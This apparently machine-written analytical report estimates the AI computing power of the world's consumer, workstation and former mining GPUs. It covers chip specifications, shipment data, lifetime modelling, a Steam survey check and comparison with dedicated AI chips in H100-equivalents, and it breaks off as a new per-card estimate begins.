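# Consumer and Gaming GPUs in Estimates of Global AI Compute

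## What consumer GPUs are and how their computing power is measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw video games and other 3D images, and it later turned out to suit artificial intelligence (AI). Consumer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and AMD's Radeon RX series, go into gaming PCs and laptops. Data centers use dedicated AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, mainly to train and run AI models.

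Most counts of the world's AI compute, its capacity for AI arithmetic, cover only dedicated AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks chip sales, estimates that the five chip families in its data make up the vast majority of the world's "dedicated" AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes NVIDIA's gaming GPUs, although the group acknowledges that some AI practitioners use them. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put global AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Calculating what share of AI compute a law or register covers requires a total, and including hundreds of millions of graphics cards might change that total a good deal or hardly at all.

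How a consumer GPU compares with a data-center GPU depends heavily on which specification is used. The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, has a higher figure than the H100 on one specification, but the H100 leads by a factor of fourteen on another.

### Why graphics hardware suits AI

A game draws each frame by running short programs called shaders, which calculate the light and color at each point of the image. These calculations are mostly independent, so a chip with thousands of small cores finishes them much sooner than a central processor with a few fast ones. The first GPUs could perform only a fixed set of graphics operations. NVIDIA, in its 2025 paper on the Blackwell generation of gaming cards, dates programmable shaders to the early 2000s. According to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, NVIDIA then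 replaced its separate units for different graphics jobs with one pool of general cores in 2006. Scientists could then use the same cores for other work.

Neural networks suit this design because most of their work is matrix multiplication. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of simple products and can be computed independently of the other entries. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models.

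In 2017 NVIDIA began adding tensor cores to its GPUs. These are circuits that only multiply and add small matrices. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. An ordinary core performs one of each. Tensor cores reached gaming cards in 2018 with the RTX series, and games use them to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Every GeForce RTX card has them and the older GTX cards do not, so any estimate of how much AI computing people's PCs could do depends on the age of their cards.

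### Which chips count

The reference case is the desktop gaming card, a board with its own memory that plugs into a slot in a PC. Gaming laptops carry GPUs with the same names but fewer cores and less memory. According to *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, a specification database, the laptop RTX 5090 has 10,496 cores and 24 GB of memory. The desktop RTX 5090 has 21,760 cores and 32 GB. The laptop chip reaches roughly 40% to 55% of the desktop card's arithmetic rate, depending on how much power the laptop allows it, so counting GPUs by name and applying the desktop figure will overstate these laptops' computing power about twofold.

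Workstation GPUs go into professional desktops for design, film and engineering, and they often use the same chips as gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and the desktop RTX 5090 gaming card both use the GB202 chip, but the RTX PRO 6000 has three times the memory.

Former mining cards are a separate class only because of how they were used. People bought large numbers of gaming cards to earn cryptocurrency, mainly Ethereum, and later resold many of them. NVIDIA tried to discourage mining with "lite hash rate" versions that mined more slowly. Its *GeForce RTX* page lists May 2021 as the shipping date for such a version of the RTX 3060 Ti. For AI purposes, a former mining card is a used gaming card, and the main risk in an estimate is counting it twice.

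The line between consumer GPUs and dedicated AI chips is not always clear. NVIDIA's L40, a data center card, uses the same AD102 chip as the RTX 4090, a gaming card. In its paper on the Ada generation, NVIDIA recommends the L40 for AI training and inference, among other uses. Epoch AI rounds L40 sales down to zero because little information about them exists. Its count therefore doesn't accurately record purchases of the AD102, whether for a gaming PC or a server rack.

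The main estimate covers discrete gaming and workstation GPUs in desktops and laptops. It excludes integrated graphics, which share a chip and memory with a PC's main processor and are mostly slow, and game consoles, whose makers restrict what software can run on them. It also excludes Apple's chips, which is the hardest exclusion to justify because their GPUs can use the computer's whole memory and people run language models on them. Leaving out Apple's chips biases the estimate downward, probably most for inference.

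### Counting operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An ordinary GPU core does two per clock cycle, one multiplication and one addition. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 such cores and a top speed, or boost clock, of 2.52 billion cycles per second, so its peak rate is 16,384 × 2 × 2.52 billion, or 82.6 trillion FLOP/s (82.6 TFLOP/s). Game reviewers usually mean this number when they write "teraflops". NVIDIA calculates its peak rates from the boost clock, and real programs run below them.

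The next thing to pin down is precision. FP32 numbers take up 32 bits, or four bytes; FP16 numbers take two bytes and FP8 numbers one. Shorter numbers are coarser, but they need less memory and smaller circuits, and a tensor core typically doubles its rate each time the length halves. Neural networks tolerate coarse numbers well, so AI developers mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit formats. (BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that is popular for training, runs at the same tensor-core rate as FP16 with FP32 accumulation on all the NVIDIA chips compared below.)

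Manufacturers can also double a figure by assuming sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros in a matrix if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Models do not normally have this pattern unless someone prunes them to fit it, so the "dense" rate, which assumes no skipping, is the safer basis for comparison. On its H100 product page, NVIDIA lists the sparse FP16 rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s. The dense rate is half that, about 989 TFLOP/s.

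A less familiar factor of two, which affects gaming cards in particular, comes from the precision in which tensor cores add up products. When a tensor core multiplies FP16 numbers, it keeps a running total in either FP16 or FP32. FP16 totals are prone to error because the format has so few digits that 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048. NVIDIA has offered FP16 multiplication with FP32 totals ("FP32 accumulation") for training since the first tensor cores, but on GeForce cards this mode runs at half speed. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 TFLOP/s with FP16 accumulation and 209.5 with FP32. NVIDIA's paper on its Blackwell workstation cards lists 503.8 TFLOP/s for the RTX PRO 6000 in both modes. That card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 and has only 11% more cores, so the halving looks like a product and pricing decision rather than a limit of the design.

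Even NVIDIA's papers give different figures for the RTX 4090's FP8 throughput with FP32 accumulation. The Ada paper lists 660.6 TFLOP/s, while the later Blackwell paper lists 330.3, which fits the pattern of the other gaming cards.

For these reasons, a card's advertised speed is a poor guide to its computing power. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). This is the sparse rate at FP4, a 4-bit format, and is 16 times the card's dense FP16 rate with FP32 accumulation. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4060 Family* page lists 242 AI TOPS for the much cheaper RTX 4060. This is the sparse FP8 rate, because the card has no FP4 mode, and is eight times its dense FP16 rate. The RTX 5090 therefore appears about 14 times as fast as the RTX 4060 in the advertised figures, but is about 7 times as fast at equal precision.

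### Memory and links

AI jobs need more than arithmetic, and their needs differ. Training builds a model from scratch. The chips run enormous amounts of data through the model, work out how each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) should change, and repeat. Fine-tuning does the same to an existing model with much less data. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, without changing its parameters.

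VRAM, the memory on a graphics card, limits how large a model the card can hold. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at FP16, which fits on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB but not on an RTX 3060 with 12 GB. Full training needs several times as much memory, because the card also has to store the values used to update each parameter.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read from its memory. It matters most in inference for a single user, where the chip reads the model's parameters for every word or so of output and does little arithmetic on each parameter. NVIDIA's gaming cards use GDDR memory, while the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the chip and costs more.

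The interconnect carries data between chips working on the same task. H100s in a server exchange data over NVLink at 900 GB/s. Current gaming cards have no NVLink and rely on PCIe, the general-purpose slot in a PC, which reaches 128 GB/s in its fifth generation and 64 GB/s in its fourth. Data moving between PCs must cross a network, and a home internet connection is hundreds or thousands of times slower than PCIe.

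### Six chips compared

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak rate by the H100's rate at the same precision, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit operations for this, in either FP8 or the integer format INT8, because developers now widely use 8-bit formats. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses 16-bit rates for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations by bit length.

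The table shows peak rates in TFLOP/s. FP32 is the rate of the ordinary cores, and FP16 is the dense tensor-core rate with FP32 accumulation. Link speeds are the total of both directions. The last two columns give one chip's computing power in H100e, first based on that FP16 rate and then on Epoch's 8-bit rate.

| Chip | FP32 | Dense FP16 | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | Fastest chip-to-chip link | H100e (FP16) | H100e (8-bit) |
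|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | PCIe 4.0 x16, 64 GB/s | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| RTX 4060 | 15.1 | 30.2 | 8 GB | 272 GB/s | PCIe 4.0 x8, 32 GB/s | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 165.2 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | PCIe 4.0 x16, 64 GB/s | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 209.5 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe 5.0 x16, 128 GB/s | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 126.0 | 503.8 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe 5.0 x16, 128 GB/s | 0.51 | 0.51 |
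| H100 SXM (data center) | 67 | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 1 | 1 |

The figures for the four larger chips come from NVIDIA. For the two cheaper cards, the tensor-core rates come from the database entries *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Full Specs* and *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4060 Full Specs*. They agree with the sparse rates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals RTX 4060 Ti, 4060 with Prices Starting at $299*, once one removes the doublings for sparsity and FP16 accumulation. Bandwidth and slot width for both cards come from TechSpot, whose reviewer complained that the RTX 4060 has a third less memory and 24% less bandwidth than its predecessor. A newer card is therefore not always better for AI. Cards with the same name can also have different amounts of memory, as NVIDIA has sold the RTX 3060 in 12 GB and 8 GB versions.

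The RTX 4090 has 1.2 times the H100's FP32 throughput but only a sixth of its dense FP16 throughput. Only the FP16 comparison has much to do with AI, since the H100's strength lies almost entirely in its tensor cores. An estimate that compared consumer GPUs with data center chips by FP32 teraflops would inflate the consumer share about sevenfold.

The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit rates is harder. Epoch AI argues that it rarely matters, because a chip's rate usually doubles when the number of bits halves. This is true of the workstation card in the table but not of GeForce cards, whose rate is reduced for FP32 accumulation but not for INT8, so their H100e doubles under Epoch's definition. The FP16 figure seems the better default. It reflects the mode that training normally needs, and it can be compared with Epoch's totals without much distortion, since the dedicated chips in those totals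 convert to H100e at about the same ratio with either rate. For 8-bit inference, the higher figure is a fair alternative.

Epoch calls H100e an imperfect proxy because real performance can diverge from specifications. For consumer cards, it can understate or overstate performance. The RTX 3060 has 2.6% of an H100's FP16 rate but 11% of its memory bandwidth, so H100e understates its performance in single-user inference on a small model. Its PCIe link is also reasonably fast for its size. But matching one H100's FP16 rate takes 39 of these cards. Together they have 468 GB of memory, nearly six times as much as the H100, but it is split into 12 GB per card. An ordinary PC has room for only a few cards, so most of the 39 would have to communicate over a network.

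## How many gaming, workstation and former mining GPUs are in use

The number of graphics cards still running in people's PCs has to be estimated from market analysts' counts of cards shipped, because no register records it. Nearly everyone uses the figures from Jon Peddie Research (JPR), which has tracked graphics boards every quarter since 1987. These figures suggest that roughly 425 million GPUs were in working order at the end of September 2026, including about 240 million desktop cards and 185 million notebook GPUs. The total could be from 280 million to 560 million, depending on how long cards last. The notebook estimate is much less certain than the desktop estimate.

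### What the shipment figures include

*PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 72.8 million PC GPUs in the third quarter of 2026. This is JPR's largest figure but the least useful one here, because most of those GPUs are integrated graphics. Treating it as a count of graphics cards would overstate the quarter's supply about fourfold.

The more useful series covers add-in boards, which are graphics cards sold separately or in desktop PCs. According to AleksandarK's *JPR* (2021), a repost of a JPR release, these boards go into desktop PCs, workstations, servers, rendering and mining farms, and scientific instruments. The totals therefore include workstation cards and the gaming cards that miners bought, although JPR's public releases don't list them separately.

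The mention of servers suggests that the older totals included some data center cards, though probably few compared with 40 or 50 million boards a year. JPR now estimates data center GPUs separately from the PC total, and Peddie puts them at 3.75 million for the third quarter of 2026, or one for every three desktop boards.

Notebook GPUs are harder to count. JPR reports the growth rate of all discrete GPU shipments, but it gave no unit total for the second quarter of 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates the total at about 20 million from JPR's other data. Subtracting 12.5 million desktop boards leaves about 7.5 million for notebooks.

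JPR's figures also have a history of errors and revisions. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) reports that JPR raised its count for the last quarter of 2025 from 11.5 million to 11.9 million by adding 400,000 AMD cards. JPR also once counted Intel data center chips as gaming GPUs. Its figures measure deliveries to the companies that build the cards, so some recent units may still be in warehouses. An error of a few percent in any one year seems likely, but it matters less than the uncertainty about lifetimes.

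### Conflicting figures for the second quarter of 2026

Reports of graphics board shipments in the second quarter of 2026 are inconsistent. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 12 million boards in its headline and 12.5 million in its text, probably because JPR's headlines often drop the decimals. The more serious discrepancy is in the growth rate, which JPR gives as 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* calculates 5.9%, using the 11.8 million boards that JPR had published for the first quarter. Growth of 10% would require a first-quarter figure closer to 11.4 million.

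The web address of the Tom's Hardware story about discrete GPUs still contains a figure of 13.24 million, which matches 11.8 million boards increased by 12.2%. But Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, reports 12.2% growth for all discrete GPUs, including those in notebooks, so the 13.24 million figure appears to mix two series.

JPR's next board report largely settles the question. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 11.2 million boards shipped in the third quarter, which implies about 12.45 million in the second. A week earlier, JPR's report on all PC GPUs had put the fall in desktop boards at only 4%, which would make the second quarter 11.7 million, but that is inconsistent with all the other board figures.

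### Shipments from 2018 to 2026

JPR's public releases give yearly totals for some years and only growth rates for others, so part of the series needs reconstruction.

The total for 2018 was probably about 44 million boards. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.8 million in the fourth quarter, 10.7% fewer than in the third and 40.2% fewer than a year earlier, which implies 9.9 million for the third quarter and 14.7 million for the fourth quarter of 2017. Notebookcheck (2018) reports a 19.2% fall between the second and third quarters, which implies 12.2 million for the second. The first-quarter figure probably lay between 12.2 and 14.7 million.

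The same method covers most of 2019. JPR's Dow reports that fourth-quarter shipments rose 33.4% from a year earlier and 12.2% from the third quarter, and Jon Peddie Research's *Global Q3 '19 Add-In Board Market Soars* (2019) reports that third-quarter shipments rose 42.2% from the second. These figures imply shipments of 7.4, 10.5 and 11.7 million boards in the last three quarters. The first-quarter figure is missing, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low* calls the 37.86 million boards shipped in 2022 the lowest total on record, so the 2019 total must have been at least slightly higher, and the table uses 38 million.

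*Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*, from JPR's news site GraphicSpeak, gives 42 million for 2020 and over 50 million for 2021. The table uses the more exact 2021 figure of 49.15 million, which Tom's Hardware published later.

The estimate for 2023 is the least certain. Shipments were 7.3 million in the last quarter of 2022. Peddie (2025) reports 8.4 million for the last quarter of 2024, 11% fewer than a year earlier, so the last quarter of 2023 was about 9.4 million. Linear interpolation between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023 gives 34 million for 2023. The table uses 32 million because sellers were still clearing unsold stock early that year. For 2024, growth rates in JPR's 2025 releases imply 9.5 million in the second quarter and 8.1 million in the third. Adding about 9 million for the first quarter and the 8.4 million for the fourth gives 35 million for the year.

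The table shows the series in millions of desktop boards, with the number still working at the end of September 2026 under three assumptions about lifetimes. The columns don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | Shipped | Basis | Working, 4-year life | Working, 6-year life | Working, 9-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44 | Growth rates, one quarter estimated | 0 | 7 | 26 |
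| 2019 | 38 | Growth rates, one quarter estimated | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| 2020 | 42 | JPR total | 3 | 19 | 33 |
| 2021 | 49 | JPR total | 10 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | JPR total | 17 | 30 | 35 |
| 2023 | 32 | Estimate between known quarters | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| 2024 | 35 | Growth rates, one quarter estimated | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| 2025 | 45 | JPR total | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| 2026, to September | 35 | JPR quarters | 35 | 35 | 35 |
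| Total | 358 | | 163 | 241 | 310 |

Only a few figures are available for notebooks. CDRinfo, quoting JPR, reports that 93 million PC GPUs of all kinds shipped in the last quarter of 2019 and that 31.9% of PCs had discrete GPUs. TechPowerUp gives 130 GPUs for every 100 PCs. These figures imply about 71.5 million PCs and 22.8 million discrete GPUs, of which about 11 million went into notebooks. In the third quarter of 2022, according to APH Networks' *Desktop GPU Sales Hit 20-Year Low*, manufacturers shipped about 7 million discrete GPUs for notebooks, close to the 7.5 million of mid-2026.

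This estimate assumes 40 million notebook GPUs a year through 2021, allowing for a strong last quarter, then 28 million a year from 2022 to 2025. JPR's growth rates for discrete GPUs imply about 21 million for the first nine months of 2026. The total since 2018 is 293 million, but it could easily be off by 50 million in either direction. The early years also include many entry-level chips that add little computing power.

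### How the memory shortage affects supply

AI data centers are taking a growing share of the world's memory production, and graphics card makers have to compete for the rest. That raises the price of cards and of the PCs that use them. The shortage increased sales at first, because gamers and PC builders expected prices to rise and bought early. Manufacturers shipped 24.3 million boards in the first half of 2026, up from 20.8 million a year earlier, though some of that rise may also have come from card makers stocking up.

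*Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that shipments fell by 9.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with a ten-year average increase of 13.6% between those quarters. JPR attributes the fall to memory prices, the earlier rush to buy, tight GPU supply, cautious PC makers and a lack of new products.

In September, JPR expected board shipments to shrink by 2.5% a year until 2030, but in November it forecast a decline of 9.1% a year, from 44.8 million boards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. If boards last six years, about 37 million would go out of use over the next twelve months, so sales of 33.6 million a year would be too low to maintain the current stock.

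High prices also give people a reason to keep old cards or buy used ones, which offsets part of the drop in sales. But JPR warns that manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on each card from one generation to the next, and for AI that could matter as much as the number of cards sold.

### From shipments to a working stock

The number of cards in working order is the sum, over all past years, of the cards shipped in each year times the fraction that survive:

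N(T) = Σ S(y) × f(T − y)

Here S(y) is the number of cards shipped in year y, and f(a) is the fraction still working at age a. The estimate uses f(a) = 0.5^((a/m)³), where m is the median lifetime, the age by which half the cards no longer work. This curve is a modeling choice that assumes nearly all cards stay in use for the first couple of years and are then retired at an increasing rate. With a median of six years, 78% of the cards from 2022 and 29% of those from 2019 still work.

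Hardly any public data shows how long gaming cards last, so each assumed lifetime relies on indirect evidence. The short case, four years, is based on JPR's forecasts of the installed base (the number of cards in use). JPR sells its estimate of the installed base, but its free releases mention a forecast. In March 2025 it expected 119 million boards in use by 2028, equal to about 3.8 years of the shipments it then expected. Its September 2026 forecast of 193 million by 2030 equals about 4.7 years of shipments.

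Those forecasts are weak evidence because they keep changing. They went from 119 million to 163 million in *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025), then to 152 million in *JPR* (GraphicSpeak, 2025), and have since passed 190 million, partly because sales recovered. JPR also doesn't explain in its releases whether a card that moves to a second owner stays in the count. Four years is therefore better as a lower bound than as a best guess.

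There is good reason to expect gaming cards to last longer than that. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that data centers may retire working chips early because newer ones do much more with the same limited supply of electricity. A gamer with one card doesn't face that limit, so an old card stays useful as long as it runs the games its owner plays, and it can then be given away or resold.

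The central case of six years fits what gamers own. In May 2026, the most common GPU among users of Steam, the largest online store for PC games, was the RTX 3060, released in early 2021. Many people bought theirs later, so the typical RTX 3060 is newer than the release date suggests, but a four-year median would make it hard to explain why the card is still the most common.

The evidence for the long case, nine years, is the small number of very old cards still in use. A reader's comment on Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) lists the GTX 1080 at 0.42% of users and the GTX 1080 Ti at 0.32%, about ten years after the GTX 1080 came out. Some cards clearly last a decade, but it is much more doubtful that half of them reach nine years, so this case is best treated as an upper bound.

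The model gives 163, 241 and 310 million desktop boards in use for lifetimes of four, six and nine years. The same lifetimes give 117, 185 and 248 million notebook GPUs, but they may be too long for notebooks, because a notebook's GPU can't be moved to another machine when the screen or mainboard fails. The combined totals are about 280, 425 and 560 million.

The model leaves out boards shipped before 2018. Including them would add about 6 million boards in the central case and about 80 million in the long case, since the industry was then shipping 50 to 70 million a year. None of the gaming cards among them has tensor cores, so including them would raise the number of cards by a much larger percentage than the total AI computing power.

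### Checking the stock against Steam

Each month, Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of users for their PC's specifications and publishes the percentage with each GPU model. Multiplying a model's percentage by the number of Steam users gives a rough number of cards. The January 2025 blog post *What’s going on with Nvidia GPUs and PC gaming power consumption* uses this method to estimate electricity consumption. It takes figures of 132 million monthly and 69 million daily users from other websites and warns that their origin is unclear. They appear to come from Valve's 2021 review, so the number of users today is probably higher.

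The monthly figure is the better one here, because a gaming PC still exists on days when nobody plays on it. In the blog post's data, the most common NVIDIA GPUs make up 78% of the survey. Adding AMD's cards and the rarer NVIDIA models brings discrete GPUs to perhaps 80% or 85%, or about 110 million.

The Steam estimate is far below even the short case of 280 million. Failures of old cards can't be the main reason for the gap. Manufacturers have shipped about 115 million desktop boards and 77 million notebook GPUs since the start of 2024. Hardly any of these have worn out, because they are less than three years old, yet together they outnumber all the discrete GPUs in the Steam estimate.

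So a large share of graphics cards must be in places the survey doesn't cover well. Office PCs and workstations rarely have Steam installed. Many gamers play on other platforms, and an internet café may have dozens of PCs but only a few in the sample. Other cards are used for AI work or not used at all. An estimate of 110 million is therefore a lower bound, but it is useful because it covers cards that people demonstrably use.

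NVIDIA's figures support a larger number. In January 2024 the company said that more than 100 million of its RTX GPUs were in PCs. With 90% of the desktop market and most of the notebook market, it has probably shipped well over 150 million more discrete GPUs since then, mostly RTX models. Even allowing for retired cards, the number of RTX GPUs must now be above 200 million. This doesn't show whether the total for all brands and generations is closer to 280 or 425 million.

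The survey is more useful for estimating the mix of models, which doesn't depend on the number of users. Mid-range cards are the most common. In May 2026 the RTX 3060 led with 4.02%, followed by the laptop RTX 4060 with 3.99% and the desktop RTX 4060 with 3.74%. Expensive cards are much rarer. The reader's list on Tom's Hardware, which seems to come from a slightly different edition of the survey, gives the RTX 4090 0.73% and the RTX 5090 0.41%. With 132 million users, that is about 1.5 million cards in total. The same reader writes that over half of PC gamers have 8 GB of graphics memory or less.

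These shares are also uncertain. Valve doesn't publish its sampling method or the minimum share a model needs to appear in the list. AMD's cards are especially hard to count because Steam reports some of them only as "AMD Radeon Graphics", a label that also covers integrated graphics. The RX 9070 XT went on sale in March 2025 but first appeared in the list for May 2026, with 1.35% of users. One reader calculated that the generic AMD label's share fell by about 1.5 percentage points that month, so Steam had probably been counting these cards under that label. Another 9% of users have models that the list groups as "Other".

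Cards no longer used for gaming drop out of the Steam survey. The RTX 4090's share of users fell from 1.18% in January 2025 to a later 0.73%. Growth in the number of Steam users, changes in the sample, and sales of used cards for AI work could each account for some of this fall. Workstation cards hardly appear in the survey. An estimate of the mix of GPU models based on Steam data is therefore likely to be accurate for mid-range cards but to miss some of the cards most useful for AI.

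### The cards that mined Ethereum

Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum by mining, which meant using a computer to make enormous numbers of random guesses at a puzzle. Each guess is a hash, and the network's hashrate is the number of guesses that all miners make per second. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners bought so many in 2021 that gamers struggled to find any, but nobody recorded the number. *Graphics Card Shipments Grew Nearly 30% to 50 Million Units in 2021* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) offers only a guess that it was large.

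The hashrate allows a better estimate, because each type of card mines at a known speed:

number of cards = network hashrate × share from GPUs ÷ average hashrate per card

Ethereum's hashrate peaked slightly above 1,000 trillion hashes per second (TH/s) in mid-2022, rounded here to 1,000. An RTX 3080 computed about 95 million hashes per second (MH/s), an RTX 3060 Ti or RTX 3070 about 60, and older cards such as AMD's RX 580 about 30. By mid-2022 miners had software that bypassed NVIDIA's limits on mining speed, so the full rates apply to most cards.

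In the low case, miners mostly used fast, recent cards. Suppose that half of the GPU hashrate came from cards at 95 MH/s and half from cards at 60 MH/s, and that specialized mining machines, which contain no GPUs, supplied 20% of the network's hashrate. Because it takes more of the slower cards to produce the same hashrate, the average per card is 73.5 MH/s, a little below the midpoint. The remaining 800 TH/s would have required about 11 million cards.

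The high case assumes that half of the hashrate came from cards at 60 MH/s, half from old cards at 30 MH/s, and none from specialized machines. The average card then ran at 40 MH/s, so 1,000 TH/s took 25 million cards. The true number was probably between the low and high cases, since miners kept older cards running as long as they earned more than their electricity cost. Even the high case is only 12% of the 211 million desktop boards the industry shipped from 2018 to 2022, though some of the mining cards were shipped before 2018.

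Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022, and all these cards lost their main source of income that day. Some owners switched to mining other coins. The hashrate of Ethereum Classic, a smaller, related coin, multiplied within days to more than 200 TH/s, roughly a fifth of Ethereum's peak. But the smaller coins paid far too little to support so many miners. Each card earned less as more joined, and many owners switched theirs off.

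Most of the other cards probably went to gamers through the used market, although no one has published a count. CGW's *JPR* (2019) reports that the end of an earlier mining boom in 2018 left AMD and NVIDIA with an oversupply of GPUs, and JPR blamed the aftermath of the boom for weak sales at the end of that year. Sales of new boards fell again in 2022 and apparently in 2023. Cheap used cards could explain this drop, but so could the end of the pandemic, when many people had just bought a PC, so the drop can't show how many mining cards were resold.

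Some former mining equipment went to AI hosting, and the companies involved are easier to trace than the cards. CoreWeave, now one of the largest AI cloud companies, began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business on data center GPUs. A typical mining rig made a poor AI server because it had a weak processor and connected each card through a single PCIe lane, which was enough for mining because the cards exchange very little data. The cards could still do AI work in a better machine. By 2022, Ethereum mining needed more than 4 GB of graphics memory, so Ethereum miners had already stopped using the cards with the least memory.

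Some cards ended up as scrap, but nobody knows how many. Constant use wears out fans, though many miners ran their cards below full power to save electricity. If half of the 25 million cards in the high case had failed or gone to recyclers soon after 2022, the central estimate of 241 million desktop boards would fall by about 3%.

None of these former mining cards should be added to the stock. JPR had already counted each gaming card when its maker received the GPU, whether a miner or a gamer bought it first, so adding the 11 to 25 million former mining cards would count most of them twice.

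The possible exception is models made only for mining, such as NVIDIA's CMP series, which has no display outputs. JPR's definition covers boards in mining farms, so its totals may include even these. NVIDIA reported about $550 million in CMP sales for the fiscal year that ended in January 2022. At $500 to $1,000 a card, that is about 550,000 to 1.1 million cards, less than 0.5% of the desktop stock.

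## From a count of cards to a total in FLOP/s

Together, the roughly 425 million working consumer and workstation GPUs can perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the dense FP16 rate with FP32 accumulation. That equals about 12 million H100e, with a plausible range of 7 to 19 million. These figures are this report's own calculation. They depend more on which cards people own than on how long the cards last.

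Dedicated AI chips totaled about 44 million H100e by the end of September 2026, so consumer GPUs now have a little over a quarter as much computing power. At the end of 2022, consumer GPUs had at least six times as much as dedicated AI chips.

### Earlier estimates

The best-documented earlier estimate is AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It starts from money instead of cards:

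capacity = Σ (spending on GPUs in year y × FLOP/s per dollar in year y × fraction still working)

AI Impacts took its spending figures from market research firms and its FLOP/s per dollar from a published trend in GPU prices and FP32 rates. It assumed that GPU lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. This gives an estimate of 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all GPUs. Google's TPUs add 2.93 × 10^19, for a total of 3.98 × 10^21.

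The estimated total ranges from 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The low figure is based on GPUs lasting three years on average and having the FLOP/s per dollar of GPU models used for machine learning. The high figure is based on every GPU sold since 2010 still working and having the FLOP/s per dollar of the best-value models.

This total is hard to use to measure consumer GPUs because the spending also covers data center cards and apparently the integrated graphics in Apple devices. A single price trend doesn't fit all of these products well. An RTX 4090 delivered about 52 billion FP32 FLOP/s per dollar at its launch price of $1,599, while an H100 at $25,000 delivers under 3 billion.

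AI Impacts also added FP32 rates for GPUs to 16-bit rates for TPUs. It justified this by saying that BF16, the TPUs' format, covers the same range of numbers as FP32, which is true but irrelevant to speed. The TPUs are under 1% of the total, so including them has little effect. Counting data center GPUs in FP32 has a much larger effect. NVIDIA's A100, the main AI chip of the time, performs 312 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic and only 19.5 in FP32, so an FP32 total omits most of the performance AI developers bought it for.

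As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model, had used about 0.01% of the world's capacity for 64 days. The group found this plausible, but a total several times larger or smaller would have seemed plausible too.

A simpler method multiplies shipments by the speed of one typical card. Assuming 12 million cards a year for five years, at 20 TFLOP/s each, gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But the industry ships about that many cards each quarter. Using 2021 shipments of 49 million cards for each year would raise the total to nearly 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

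The 20 TFLOP/s figure is also questionable. It is the FP16 rate, without tensor cores, of the RTX 2080, a fast gaming card from 2018. With tensor cores, the card reaches about 40 TFLOP/s at FP32 accumulation, but most cards sold in those years were much slower than an RTX 2080. The method also leaves out notebook GPUs, and the board totals include some data center cards.

### A new estimate by type of card

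This estimate multiplies the number of working cards of each type by their dense FP16 rate and adds up the results. The dense FP16 rate is twice the FP32 rate for the GeForce RTX 30, 40 and 50 series, and four times for the RTX 20 series. The FP32 rate follows from the number of cores and the clock speed. Older cards have no tensor cores, so the estimate uses the rate of their ordinary cores.

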